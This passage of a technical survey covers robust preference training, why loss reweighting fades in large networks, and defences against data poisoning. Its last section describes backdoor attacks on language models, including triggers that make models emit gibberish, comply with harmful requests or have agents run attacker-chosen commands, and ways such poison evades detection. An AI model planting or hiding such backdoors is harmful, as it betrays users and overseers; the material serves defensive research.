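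RW-DPO's simulations show the same effect with the method held fixed. When flips could occur at any true margin above 1.5, the method found 70% of the flipped labels with a precision of 0.83. When flips occurred only above 4.5, it found 98% with a precision of 0.94.

Luo and colleagues did not run Hölder-DPO, so we can't rule out that it is also the better detector. The training settings also differed, with Hölder-DPO trained for three epochs at β = 0.1 and RW-DPO for two epochs at β = 0.01. But the near-perfect result is a poor guide to ordinary preference data, where annotators are most likely to disagree on close calls. Nobody knows which labels in Anthropic HH itself are wrong, so no detection rate can be calculated for it.

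### Discounting by possible damage

Hölder-DPO and RW-DPO both look for labels that fit badly, but an attacker can try to avoid producing such labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai instead discount the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, whether or not those labels look wrong.

The damage from a flipped label can be calculated in advance for log-linear models, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. Let v be the difference between the features of the two responses. Training on a pair pushes the parameters along βv with strength 1 − σ(d). If the label is flipped, the push is in the opposite direction with strength σ(d). The two strengths add up to 1, so a flip changes the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the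 current fit. The length of βv is the pair's impact score, which is the same whether or not the recorded label is correct.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the pair ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where τ sets how gradual the discounting is. Both have a fixed budget of K pairs, so they are forms of fixed trimming even though Soft-Trim-K uses smooth weights. An attacker can't protect a flipped label by making it fit well, but correctly labelled pairs that fit well can be discounted too. The pairs with the highest scores are those whose responses differ most, and they are often the most informative.

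The guarantee holds for any set of up to K flips. With N pairs in total, Trim-K's gradient differs from that of DPO on correct labels by at most the bias from discarding good pairs plus

K × (highest remaining score) / (N − K)

Yang and colleagues use this to bound how far training can drift, assuming that the parameters stay within a bounded region and each step uses all the data. The theory covers only log-linear models. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so a ranking made at the start can become outdated.

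The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments with fixed features from a small text-embedding model, without fine-tuning a language model. It flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or in a targeted attack. In the targeted attack, the attacker chose a target solution on the opposite side of the reference model from the clean solution, then picked flips whose vectors βv summed to the gradient change needed to make training settle there.

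The table gives the distance (KL divergence) of each method's result from the model that DPO learns from the unflipped labels. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K have a budget of 30% in every column, including the one without flips. The regularised versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. rDPO receives the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
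| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, regularised | | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

When the attacker flips the highest-scoring pairs, hard trimming removes every flipped label, so its result is no further from clean DPO than it is without an attack. Soft trimming keeps some of the flipped labels' influence and does less well in this case.

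Both methods do worse than no defence against the targeted attack. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 with the highest scores. Removing those 48,000 pairs therefore reduced the share of flipped labels only from 30% to about 25%, and also removed almost 28,000 correctly labelled pairs.

Regularisation helps much more, reducing the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K brings it down to 0.118. But on unattacked data, the same regularisation moves the model 0.069 away from clean DPO, almost four times as far as hard trimming. rDPO was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, which shows that a correction for random errors can fail badly when an attacker chooses the errors.

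Yang and colleagues point out that a 30% flip rate is a severe test, and they repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on three data sets with 6,000 training pairs each. When 5% of the labels were flipped, every regularised method ended up further from clean DPO than undefended training did. On the Reddit data, the distance was 0.030 for regularised Trim-K and 0.015 for undefended DPO.

They also tried choosing the budget with a validation set, measuring distance from a clean DPO model that a real defender wouldn't have. Although the targeted attack had flipped 20% of the labels, the best budget for Trim-K without regularisation was zero in eight of nine runs.

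## Where the fixed-model assumption fails in large networks

The theory of weighted likelihood assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows, so that data accumulate around every point. A large network can have more parameters than training examples, and several steps of the theory then fail. Most inputs to a large network also occur only once. Similarly, most preference pairs have only one label, which limits how well any method can detect a flipped label.

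### One observation per input

Comparing the data with the model at a point was easy for the fruit flies, because 23 of the 34 males had the same count. It is much harder for images and texts, which rarely repeat. Feldman notes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the probability of any single input in a high-dimensional problem is exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

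Suppose a classifier gives the recorded label of a photograph the probability p. The photograph occurs once, so the observed share of that label among identical photographs is 1, and the Pearson residual is 1/p − 1. Putting this into the Hellinger weight gives

w = 2√p − p

which is 0.997 for p = 0.9 and 0.53 for p = 0.1. The weight now depends only on the model's own probability, as it does in generalised cross-entropy, because a single label says almost nothing about whether the data agree with the model.

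This brings back the bias of generalised cross-entropy, and the method loses full efficiency. Suppose 90% of annotators would call a kind of image a cat and 10% a fox. Even when the network gives exactly these probabilities, the "fox" labels get a weight of 0.53, and the fitted probability of "cat" rises to about 0.96. More data doesn't help, because each new image also comes with only one label.

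A language model assigns a probability to every text, but this doesn't make it easier to compare the model with the data. A passage of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If it occurs once among a billion passages, its share of the data is 10⁹¹ times the probability the model assigns it. Every passage would look like an extreme outlier unless the data were smoothed first, and smoothing requires a good measure of similarity between texts.

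One can also group examples, for instance by the network's confidence, and compare predicted and observed frequencies within each group. If the network gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 examples before training on them, about 900 of those choices should match the recorded labels. A shortfall shows that something is wrong with the labels or the network, but not which labels to discount.

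### Fitting everything

Residuals also disappear when the model fits every example. According to Feldman, deep networks typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data even when their test accuracy is only 50–80%. Once a network has memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.999, the Hellinger weight is 1 to six decimal places, so weights computed at that stage do not discount the wrong label.

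Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, considered weights that a second model learns alongside the classifier. They conjectured that if the classifier can separate the training data, the learned weights will end up the same for every example. This happened in their small experiments on artificial data.

A weight that depends on the fit can also get stuck near zero. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of one in a million, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 gives that label a weight of 0.00006, so the label barely affects training and may stay unfitted. This depends on whether the weight falls before the network fits the label. Since networks tend to learn correct labels first, one could compute the weights early and freeze them, but this works only if a small fixed weight keeps the network from fitting the wrong label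 later.

### Why a small weight may not be enough

Cross-entropy for an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when the margin is large. Multiplying by a weight w gives

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m + log(1/w)))

so the weight acts like an addition of log(1/w) to the margin. For w = 0.01 the addition is 4.6. This matters a great deal when margins are around 2 and very little when they are in the hundreds.

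For example, take a classifier on a line, with a positive example at +1 and a negative one at −1. The classifier's score is a(x − c), where c is the boundary and a is the slope. The two margins are a(1 − c) and a(1 + c). If the negative example has weight w, the loss is

e^(−a(1 − c)) + w e^(−a(1 + c))

and for a given slope it is lowest at c = −log(1/w) / (2a). Without weights the boundary is at 0. The table shows where it lies when w = 0.01.

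| Slope | Boundary | Does the classifier fit the discounted example? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1.15 | No |
| 5 | −0.46 | Yes |
| 10 | −0.23 | Yes |
| 20 | −0.12 | Yes |

If the label at −1 is wrong, the classifier does what we want only while the slope is small. Training keeps increasing the slope, because a steeper separating classifier always has a lower loss. At w = 0 the addition to the margin is infinite, and no example constrains the boundary on that side, whatever the slope. Removing an example therefore has a lasting effect, unlike giving it a weight of 0.01.

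But the slope grows slowly. Under gradient descent with a constant learning rate, it increases roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a slope of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier's boundary converges to the one with the largest margin for any weights that lie between two positive limits. The gap between the two boundaries shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps.

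In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already seen the effect in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but by the end the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. The same was true when they flipped 5% of the labels in each class. Removing images from one class did have a lasting effect on the predictions.

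These weights applied to whole classes and were fixed in advance. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, which is closer to weighted likelihood. ("ERM" is ordinary unweighted training.) Their argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Every gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so training that reaches a perfect fit ends at the same parameters whatever the weights.

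Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with squared loss. To guarantee that training reaches a perfect fit, they assume that each weight settles at a value above zero. Trimming sets some weights to zero, so the guarantee does not apply to it. The guarantee also may not apply to a redescending method that drives some weights towards zero.

### Regularisation, early stopping and other losses

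Weights can matter again if something stops the network from fitting every label. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same difference, but only when the training classes were balanced.

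The penalty has to be fairly strong. Zhai and colleagues show that if a very wide regularised network still gets its training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of the ordinary network by at most order √ε. A penalty that changes the predictions substantially must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. A worse fit to wrong labels is no drawback in itself, since a model that ignores them has to fit them badly. But an L2 penalty also worsens the fit to correct labels. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect of a given weight then also depends on the strength of the penalty, with no obvious rule for choosing it.

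Stopping early is another option. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also show, in a simplified model of the problem, that weights change how fast the network learns each distinction but not the end state. Discounting badly fitting examples would likewise delay the point at which the network memorises them.

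In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure instead to the exponential shape of the loss. They propose losses that fall as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. With this loss, a weight w gives w/m = 1/(m/w), so the weight multiplies the margin by 1/w instead of adding to it, and its effect does not fade as margins grow. In the example on the line, a weight of 0.01 would put the boundary at −0.82 however large the slope became.

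In tests on unbalanced image data, with networks trained until they fitted every example, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. But a boundary at −0.82 has not passed −1, so the classifier still fits the discounted label. That may be fine for correcting class imbalance, but if the label is wrong, the classifier would still predict it in a small region around the example. This is less harmful than a large region, but the label is not ignored.

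Another option is to train fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when only the last layer is retrained, which leaves fewer trainable parameters than examples. It also cites evidence that weighting affects larger models less. This may partly explain why soft weights worked for LiNC, which updated only the last layers of a network.

### A substitute for efficiency

The classical definition of efficiency relies on the Fisher information. With several parameters, this is a matrix, and the lowest possible variance depends on its inverse. In a large network, this matrix usually has no inverse.

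Different parameter values can give the same predictions, even in a model with only two parameters. If the model predicts a × b × x, then a = 2 and b = 3 give the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6. The data can determine only the product, so no amount of data makes the variance of a or b small. Networks have a great many combinations of parameters that make the same predictions, and if there are more parameters than examples, the training data cannot determine all of them.

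Predictions can still be compared, so one substitute is to train with weights on n clean examples and find the number m of clean examples at which ordinary training reaches the same test loss. The ratio m/n measures how much of the data the weighting effectively uses. In a regular model with k parameters, maximum likelihood on n examples has an expected test loss about k/(2n) above the minimum, and an estimator with efficiency e has about k/(2ne). Maximum likelihood on m examples matches that estimator when m = en, so m/n equals the classical efficiency wherever the classical definition applies.

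The clean-data results for image classifiers do not give this ratio, because they compare accuracy at a single sample size. In the ANTIDOTE comparison, the error on clean images was 10.6% with generalised cross-entropy and 9.5% with cross-entropy. This difference of about one percentage point is equivalent to losing about 20% of the data if error falls in proportion to 1/√n, or about 28% if it falls in proportion to 1/∛n.

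The ratio also depends on whether the metric is test loss or accuracy, since discounting can improve one and worsen the other. An average over all test examples can hide large losses in small groups.

### Rare examples

An example can fit badly because its label is wrong or because the training data contains nothing else like it. Feldman argues that a learning algorithm often cannot distinguish the two cases, and that for many data sets the best policy is to fit such examples anyway.

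One of his examples has two kinds of groups. In a version with 10,000 training examples, half the population belongs to 5,000 groups that each make up one in 10,000 people. The other half belongs to 50 million groups that each make up one in 100 million. In the training set, about 1,840 groups of the first kind and about 5,000 of the second will be represented by only one person, and these people will all look equally unusual.

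Suppose there are two possible labels, every member of a group has the same label, and the learner can only guess for groups it has not seen. Fitting the 5,000 examples from tiny groups gains almost nothing, because those groups will rarely appear again. The other 1,840 come from groups that make up about 18% of the population. A learner that fits every example has an error of about 34%, while one that fits no lone examples has an error of about 43%. Since the learner can't tell the useful examples from the useless ones, it should fit both.

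Feldman also considers a more realistic spread of group sizes, in which the second most common group is half as large as the most common, the third most common is one-third as large, and so on. With 50,000 groups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. The lowest possible error is about 15%, and failing to fit these lone examples adds about seven percentage points.

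Fitting a lone example can still reduce error substantially when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels in the two-class example are flipped at random, fitting a lone example gives its group an error of 10% instead of 50%. The case for discounting is much stronger when an example has many close neighbours with a different label, because the learner can infer the correct label from them and, as Feldman notes, memorising the wrong one can be harmful.

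Evidence from real data supports at least part of this argument. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated how removing individual training images changes a network's predictions. The memorised images included outliers and mislabelled ones, but also images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts those results as further support, but cautions that memorising errors may hurt performance when the noise rate is high and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets.

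Methods that limit the influence of each example give some idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model memorises less. Feldman cites a privacy-preserving training method that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy protection. Such methods also add random noise, so lost memorisation does not explain the whole gap. Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, and he cites experiments that found this pattern.

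People who want to protect small groups often use loss in the opposite way. Group DRO, one of the methods Zhai and colleagues analyse, repeatedly multiplies the weight of each group by

exp(ν × average loss of the group)

where ν is a positive constant. ANTIDOTE uses the same kind of formula with the sign reversed. Group DRO raises the weight of a rare group that the model handles badly, whereas ANTIDOTE lowers the weight of each badly fitting example in it. The loss alone can't show which is right. Group DRO avoids the question by taking group membership as given, which amounts to assuming that the group's labels are worth learning.

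### Ambiguous examples

A correct label can also fit badly because the example is ambiguous. *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) studies this in language models fine-tuned with a method that saves memory by never computing gradients. At each step, the method changes all the parameters slightly in a random direction and measures how each example's loss responds. Clipping limits each response to between −c and c before the responses are averaged.

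On average, clipping gives an example whose gradient has size g the weight

2Φ(c/g) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The weight is 0.95 when g is half of c, 0.68 when they are equal, and 0.08 when g is ten times c. The example's total pull, which is the weight times g, levels off at about 0.8c. Clipping therefore limits the influence of badly fitting examples without bringing it back to zero.

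Most of the experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Clipping raised accuracy, averaged over five runs, from 80.9% to between 82.6% and 83.0%, depending on the threshold. When Gollapudi and colleagues gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels, accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without.

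Some of the examples that clipping affected most often were clearly mislabelled. In one, the first sentence describes an excavator digging a hole and the second says that a child was there, yet the pair is labelled as if the first implied the second. Others were ambiguous, such as a pair where the question is whether a street scene with bright lights and glass buildings implies that the buildings are brightly lit.

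To separate the two kinds, Gollapudi and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of 1,536 pairs. They then set apart a second group, about 15% of the pairs, whose labels they had not changed but which clipping had affected more than 375 of the roughly 417 times each pair came up in training. This group may contain some original labelling errors as well as ambiguous pairs. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

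| Training data | Without clipping | With clipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy pairs only | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Easy and difficult pairs | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Easy pairs and flipped labels | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| All three | 77.6 | 79.4 |

Without clipping, both the difficult pairs and the flipped labels lowered accuracy. Removing them made clipping unnecessary. The differences of about one point are uncertain because results varied noticeably between runs in the earlier experiment.

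The difficult pairs still helped keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. When Gollapudi and colleagues removed them from the unclipped training data with no flipped labels, the share of predictions made with more than 93% confidence rose from about 23% to over 53%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.2 to 5.7 percentage points. With clipping, removing them raised the gap from 12.0 to 14.9 points.

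An ambiguous example normally penalises a model for being too sure of either answer. Discounting it removes that penalty, much as discounting the "fox" labels moved the estimate for "cat" from 0.90 to 0.96. Test loss shows the same overconfidence. In one comparison on the original labels, clipping with a threshold of 10 improved accuracy but raised test loss from 0.45 to 0.70. Clipping is therefore better suited to tasks that need the right answer than to those that need a reliable probability.

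The accuracy gain also seems to depend on the unusual training method. With ordinary gradients, clipping each example raised accuracy on SNLI only from 87.8% to 88.2% in a single run, though both figures are well above the best result without gradients. Gollapudi and colleagues attribute part of the larger gain without gradients to the random directions used in training, because clipping also limits the noise these directions add, which allows faster training.

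### Training that stops before a perfect fit

Large language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. In a single pass, the model's loss on a text is in effect a test loss, because it has not yet trained on that text. A corrupted text can't have a low loss through memorisation unless copies of it came earlier.

There is also a limit to how well any model can fit language, because many different words can correctly follow the same opening. The loss can't fall to zero on all of them, so the weights continue to affect the result. Xu and colleagues show this for linear classifiers, where weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate. Short openings also recur many times in a large body of text, so one could compare the observed and predicted frequencies of the words that follow them, as weighted likelihood requires.

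Light fine-tuning may also stop before weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In the clipping experiments, training and test accuracy stayed close, which suggests that the models had memorised little.

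The classical theory is therefore more likely to describe these cases, at least for residuals and small weights. But rare and ambiguous texts are still hard to distinguish from bad ones. *ToReMi* (2025), which adjusts the weights of pretraining texts by topic, notes that researchers use high loss to identify both challenging and noisy samples.

Some researchers give badly fitting text more weight instead of less. According to *DataFlex* (2026), Sow and colleagues gave larger weights to samples with higher loss and reported faster convergence and better overall performance. Chen and colleagues likewise found that emphasising hard samples helped when they continued training an existing model. These results suggest that, in the data they used, high loss was more often a sign of something left to learn than of corruption. They don't show what would happen if the data contained many more bad texts,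 whose influence the same weighting would increase.

Reweighting can also change what a model learns in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reweights the losses of whole domains during pretraining and reports better performance on downstream tasks. It warns that reweighting may also change how much biases and harmful content in the training data influence the model, but it did not measure this effect.

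## Deliberately poisoned data in large models

The loss on a text doesn't show whether the text is corrupt. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to learn the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, so the attack works best when its examples are easy to fit. A method that discounts only examples the model fits badly will then leave the poisoned ones at full weight.

### Backdoors that fit well

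In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) planted nine kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10, altering 10% of the training images each time. They tracked the average loss on altered and clean images separately. The loss fell faster on altered images than on clean ones in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on altered images also fell faster for the more successful attacks.

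To recognise a bird, a network must combine many features that vary between photographs. A trigger always comes with the same label, and in the simplest attacks it looks the same every time, so the network can fit all the altered images with one rule.

Suppose early in training the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95 on altered images and 0.30 on typical clean ones. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 then gives them weights of 0.96 and 0.43. The altered images are 10% of the data but have 20% of the total weight. Trimming the worst-fitting tenth would remove only clean images and so raise the altered share from 10% to 11%. By this stage the network has learned the trigger, and neither method would undo that.

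Altered images with changed labels may still fit badly under a model that never trained on them. The flipped labels in Dey and Islam's work stood out in the same way when the features came from a public network. But looking for poor fit doesn't help against clean-label attacks, which leave the labels unchanged.

Li, Koren and colleagues found that simply removing the lowest-loss examples early in training, instead of the highest-loss ones, doesn't work. Some altered images still have a high loss at that point, and several attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too.

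Their own method first widens the gap in loss between clean and altered images. Whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up, which keeps most clean images near that level while the altered ones fall below it. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to fit those badly and the rest well. Isolating 1% was enough even when half the images were altered, because breaking the link between trigger and label for a few images breaks it for all of them. Across ten attacks, accuracy on clean images was almost the same as after training on clean data, and the backdoors worked about as often as random guessing would.

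This method also isolates a fixed share of the data, whether or not any of it is poisoned. On a clean set of 50,000 images, it would presumably isolate the 500 with the lowest loss and train the network to get them wrong. It also conflicts with the methods for mislabelled data, which discount examples with a high loss. A defender who expects both problems would have to distrust the examples with the lowest losses and those with the highest.

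### Looking for a shared direction

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) score examples along the direction in which they vary most, remove those with the highest scores and retrain, as SEVER does. But they compute the scores from the network's internal representations instead of from gradients or the loss, and they handle each label's examples separately.

The method works only if the network has learned the backdoor. A network that relies on the trigger has to represent it strongly, which separates the altered examples from the rest. The same calculation on the raw images didn't find the altered examples.

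On CIFAR-10, 250 altered images, equal to 5% of one label's examples, made the network misclassify about 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The supporting theory assumes that the clean and altered groups each have variance of at most σ² in every direction. If ε is the altered share, the two groups separate almost completely when their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. This distance is 11σ at a share of 5% and 35σ at 0.5%, so the means must be further apart for the theory to guarantee detection of a smaller attack.

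The user must also supply an upper bound on the number of altered examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many examples from every label. With a bound of 250 and ten labels, it discards 3,750 images. At least 3,500 of these, about 7% of the training set, are clean.

The separation isn't guaranteed either. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images in most tests, because the representations of poisoned and clean images hardly differed. Among later methods, SPECTRE (2021) estimates the clean data's variation more robustly, and GraCeFul clusters the gradients of individual examples instead of their representations.

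*GradSentry* avoids comparing examples with one another. It takes the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and computes its 16 largest singular values. These measure how much of the gradient lies along each of 16 directions. Scaled to sum to 1, they give the score

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

which is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equal. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, perhaps because they teach the ordinary task and the trigger at once. The cut-off is the valley between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

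In 16 tests on question-answering data with 10% poison, GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced the attacks' success to zero. The published results for one of the four data sets imply that it also removed 8–10% of the clean examples. All the attacks added the same text to the answers, so the tests don't show how well GradSentry's score works for less uniform behaviour.

### Backdoor or natural feature?

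These methods all assume something about how a backdoor differs from honest data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that such assumptions are unavoidable. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat, but an honest data set could also include some cats wearing hats.

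An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues got an ordinary ImageNet classifier to predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors.

If an attacker and an honest photographer could have produced the same data set, no calculation on the data can show which of them did. The ten 21s among 90 zeros posed the same problem, and a Poisson model solved it by specifying what clean counts look like. Nobody has a comparable model of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore sort the existing defences by what they assume instead:

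| Assumption | Where it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's representations | The attacker makes the representations similar |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | Clean-label attacks |
| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Rare features matter too |

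Weighting by misfit is closest to the third row, because it relies on bad examples conflicting with the rest of the data. The last failure comes from Feldman's argument about rare examples, which Khaddaj and colleagues cite.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that has it greatly improves the model's margin on other examples that have it. To measure this for a red square planted in 1% of CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Their practical algorithm uses an approximation that needs less computation. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

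This bases the assumption on what makes a backdoor dangerous, which seems better than guessing the trigger's shape. But in a clean data set, the strongest feature is a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each extra photograph of it helps a lot. A method that removes the strongest feature could therefore discard some of the most useful examples.

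### What small numbers do to a fixed budget

Large language models train on so much text that an attack can succeed by poisoning a negligible share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

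Suppose a defender trims 1% of the training text and catches all 250 poisoned documents, which average 1,680 tokens and total 420,000. If clean documents have the same average length, the defender also loses clean text as follows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Clean documents discarded per poisoned one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 285 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 950 |
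| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 3,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 6,200 |

For the largest model, that is about 1.5 million clean documents, and this is the best case. A ranking no better than chance would catch two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

The defender may not need to catch every poisoned document. Since 100 were too few for the attack to work, removing 150 of the 250 might be enough. But if the attacker plants 2,500, the defender would have to remove 96% of them to leave only 100, and 2,500 documents are still less than 0.002% of the largest model's data.

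Ranking by loss might have worked in this experiment, because the poisoned documents contain tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000. No model can predict those tokens, so their loss stays high even after the model has learned the backdoor. However, the experiment's result also held for attacks that used readable text. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the trigger made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

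A likely reason is that the trigger appears in almost no clean text, so nearly all the documents that contain it are poisoned, however large the data set is. As with the reviews of a single brand, the attacker controls most of the relevant examples, and a high breakdown point for the overall fit gives no protection.

In at least one attack, the share of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their number. The post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes this attack, which shifts a model's opinions. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones.

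Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors survive such training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token data set, trained models on it, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the models issue a command chosen by the attacker when they saw a kind of file path that can occur in ordinary requests.

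Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. The chance on a single attempt can be much lower. If it were the same for every request, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

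The most effective documents were ordinary prose that stated the planted rule as a fact, so filters had little to detect. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests. With a rarer trigger, the largest model's rate was 20.0% in one run at the full dose and 1.4% with only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. This behaviour seems to take more poison than gibberish does, but a 1% trim that caught all 2,500 would still discard about 2,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, again assuming equal lengths.

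Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned data. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

### Letting the data set the amount

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to use the data to choose how much to remove. Their method filters image-text pairs before training and does not require knowledge of the attack or the poisoned share. It uses public models to compute six measurements for each pair, including whether similar images have similar captions and how often a phrase recurs across the data set. It then builds five rankings from these measurements and counts how many place each pair in the top tenth.

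For each share p that it might remove, TraceGuard calculates c, the average count inside the suspicious set minus the average outside it. It starts with the p that maximises

p × (c − 2)

so a larger set wins only if its members still stand out. With c = 4 for the top 5% and 2.8 for the top 10%, the scores are 0.10 and 0.08, and it picks 5%. It may then replace this set with a more coherent one, for example all the pairs that share an unusual phrase.

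Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In a comparison on five of the attacks, success rates were at most 3.2% after TraceGuard but 59–100% after trimming a fixed 5% of the data. On two of the five data sets, TraceGuard also removed 5%, so its advantage there came from which examples it removed, not how many.

Tests with larger poisoned shares separate the two questions better. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, after each cut. The "true share" cut removes exactly as much data as the attacker poisoned.

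| Attack | Poisoned share | Alternative cut | After TraceGuard | After the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP++ | 20% | Fixed 5% | 4.0 | 97.6 |
| TokenSwap | 50% | True share | 4.4 | 20.3 |
| Concept-Guided | 20% | True share | 90.4 | 0.01 |

When 20% of the data is poisoned, a 5% cut can remove at most a quarter of the poison, so adapting the amount removed clearly helps in the first row. In the second row, both methods removed half the data, but the cut at the true share caught only 51% of the poison, about as much as random removal would. Knowing the contamination rate helps little if the ranking is poor. In the third row, the ranking was good, but TraceGuard's own selection found only 3% of the poison.

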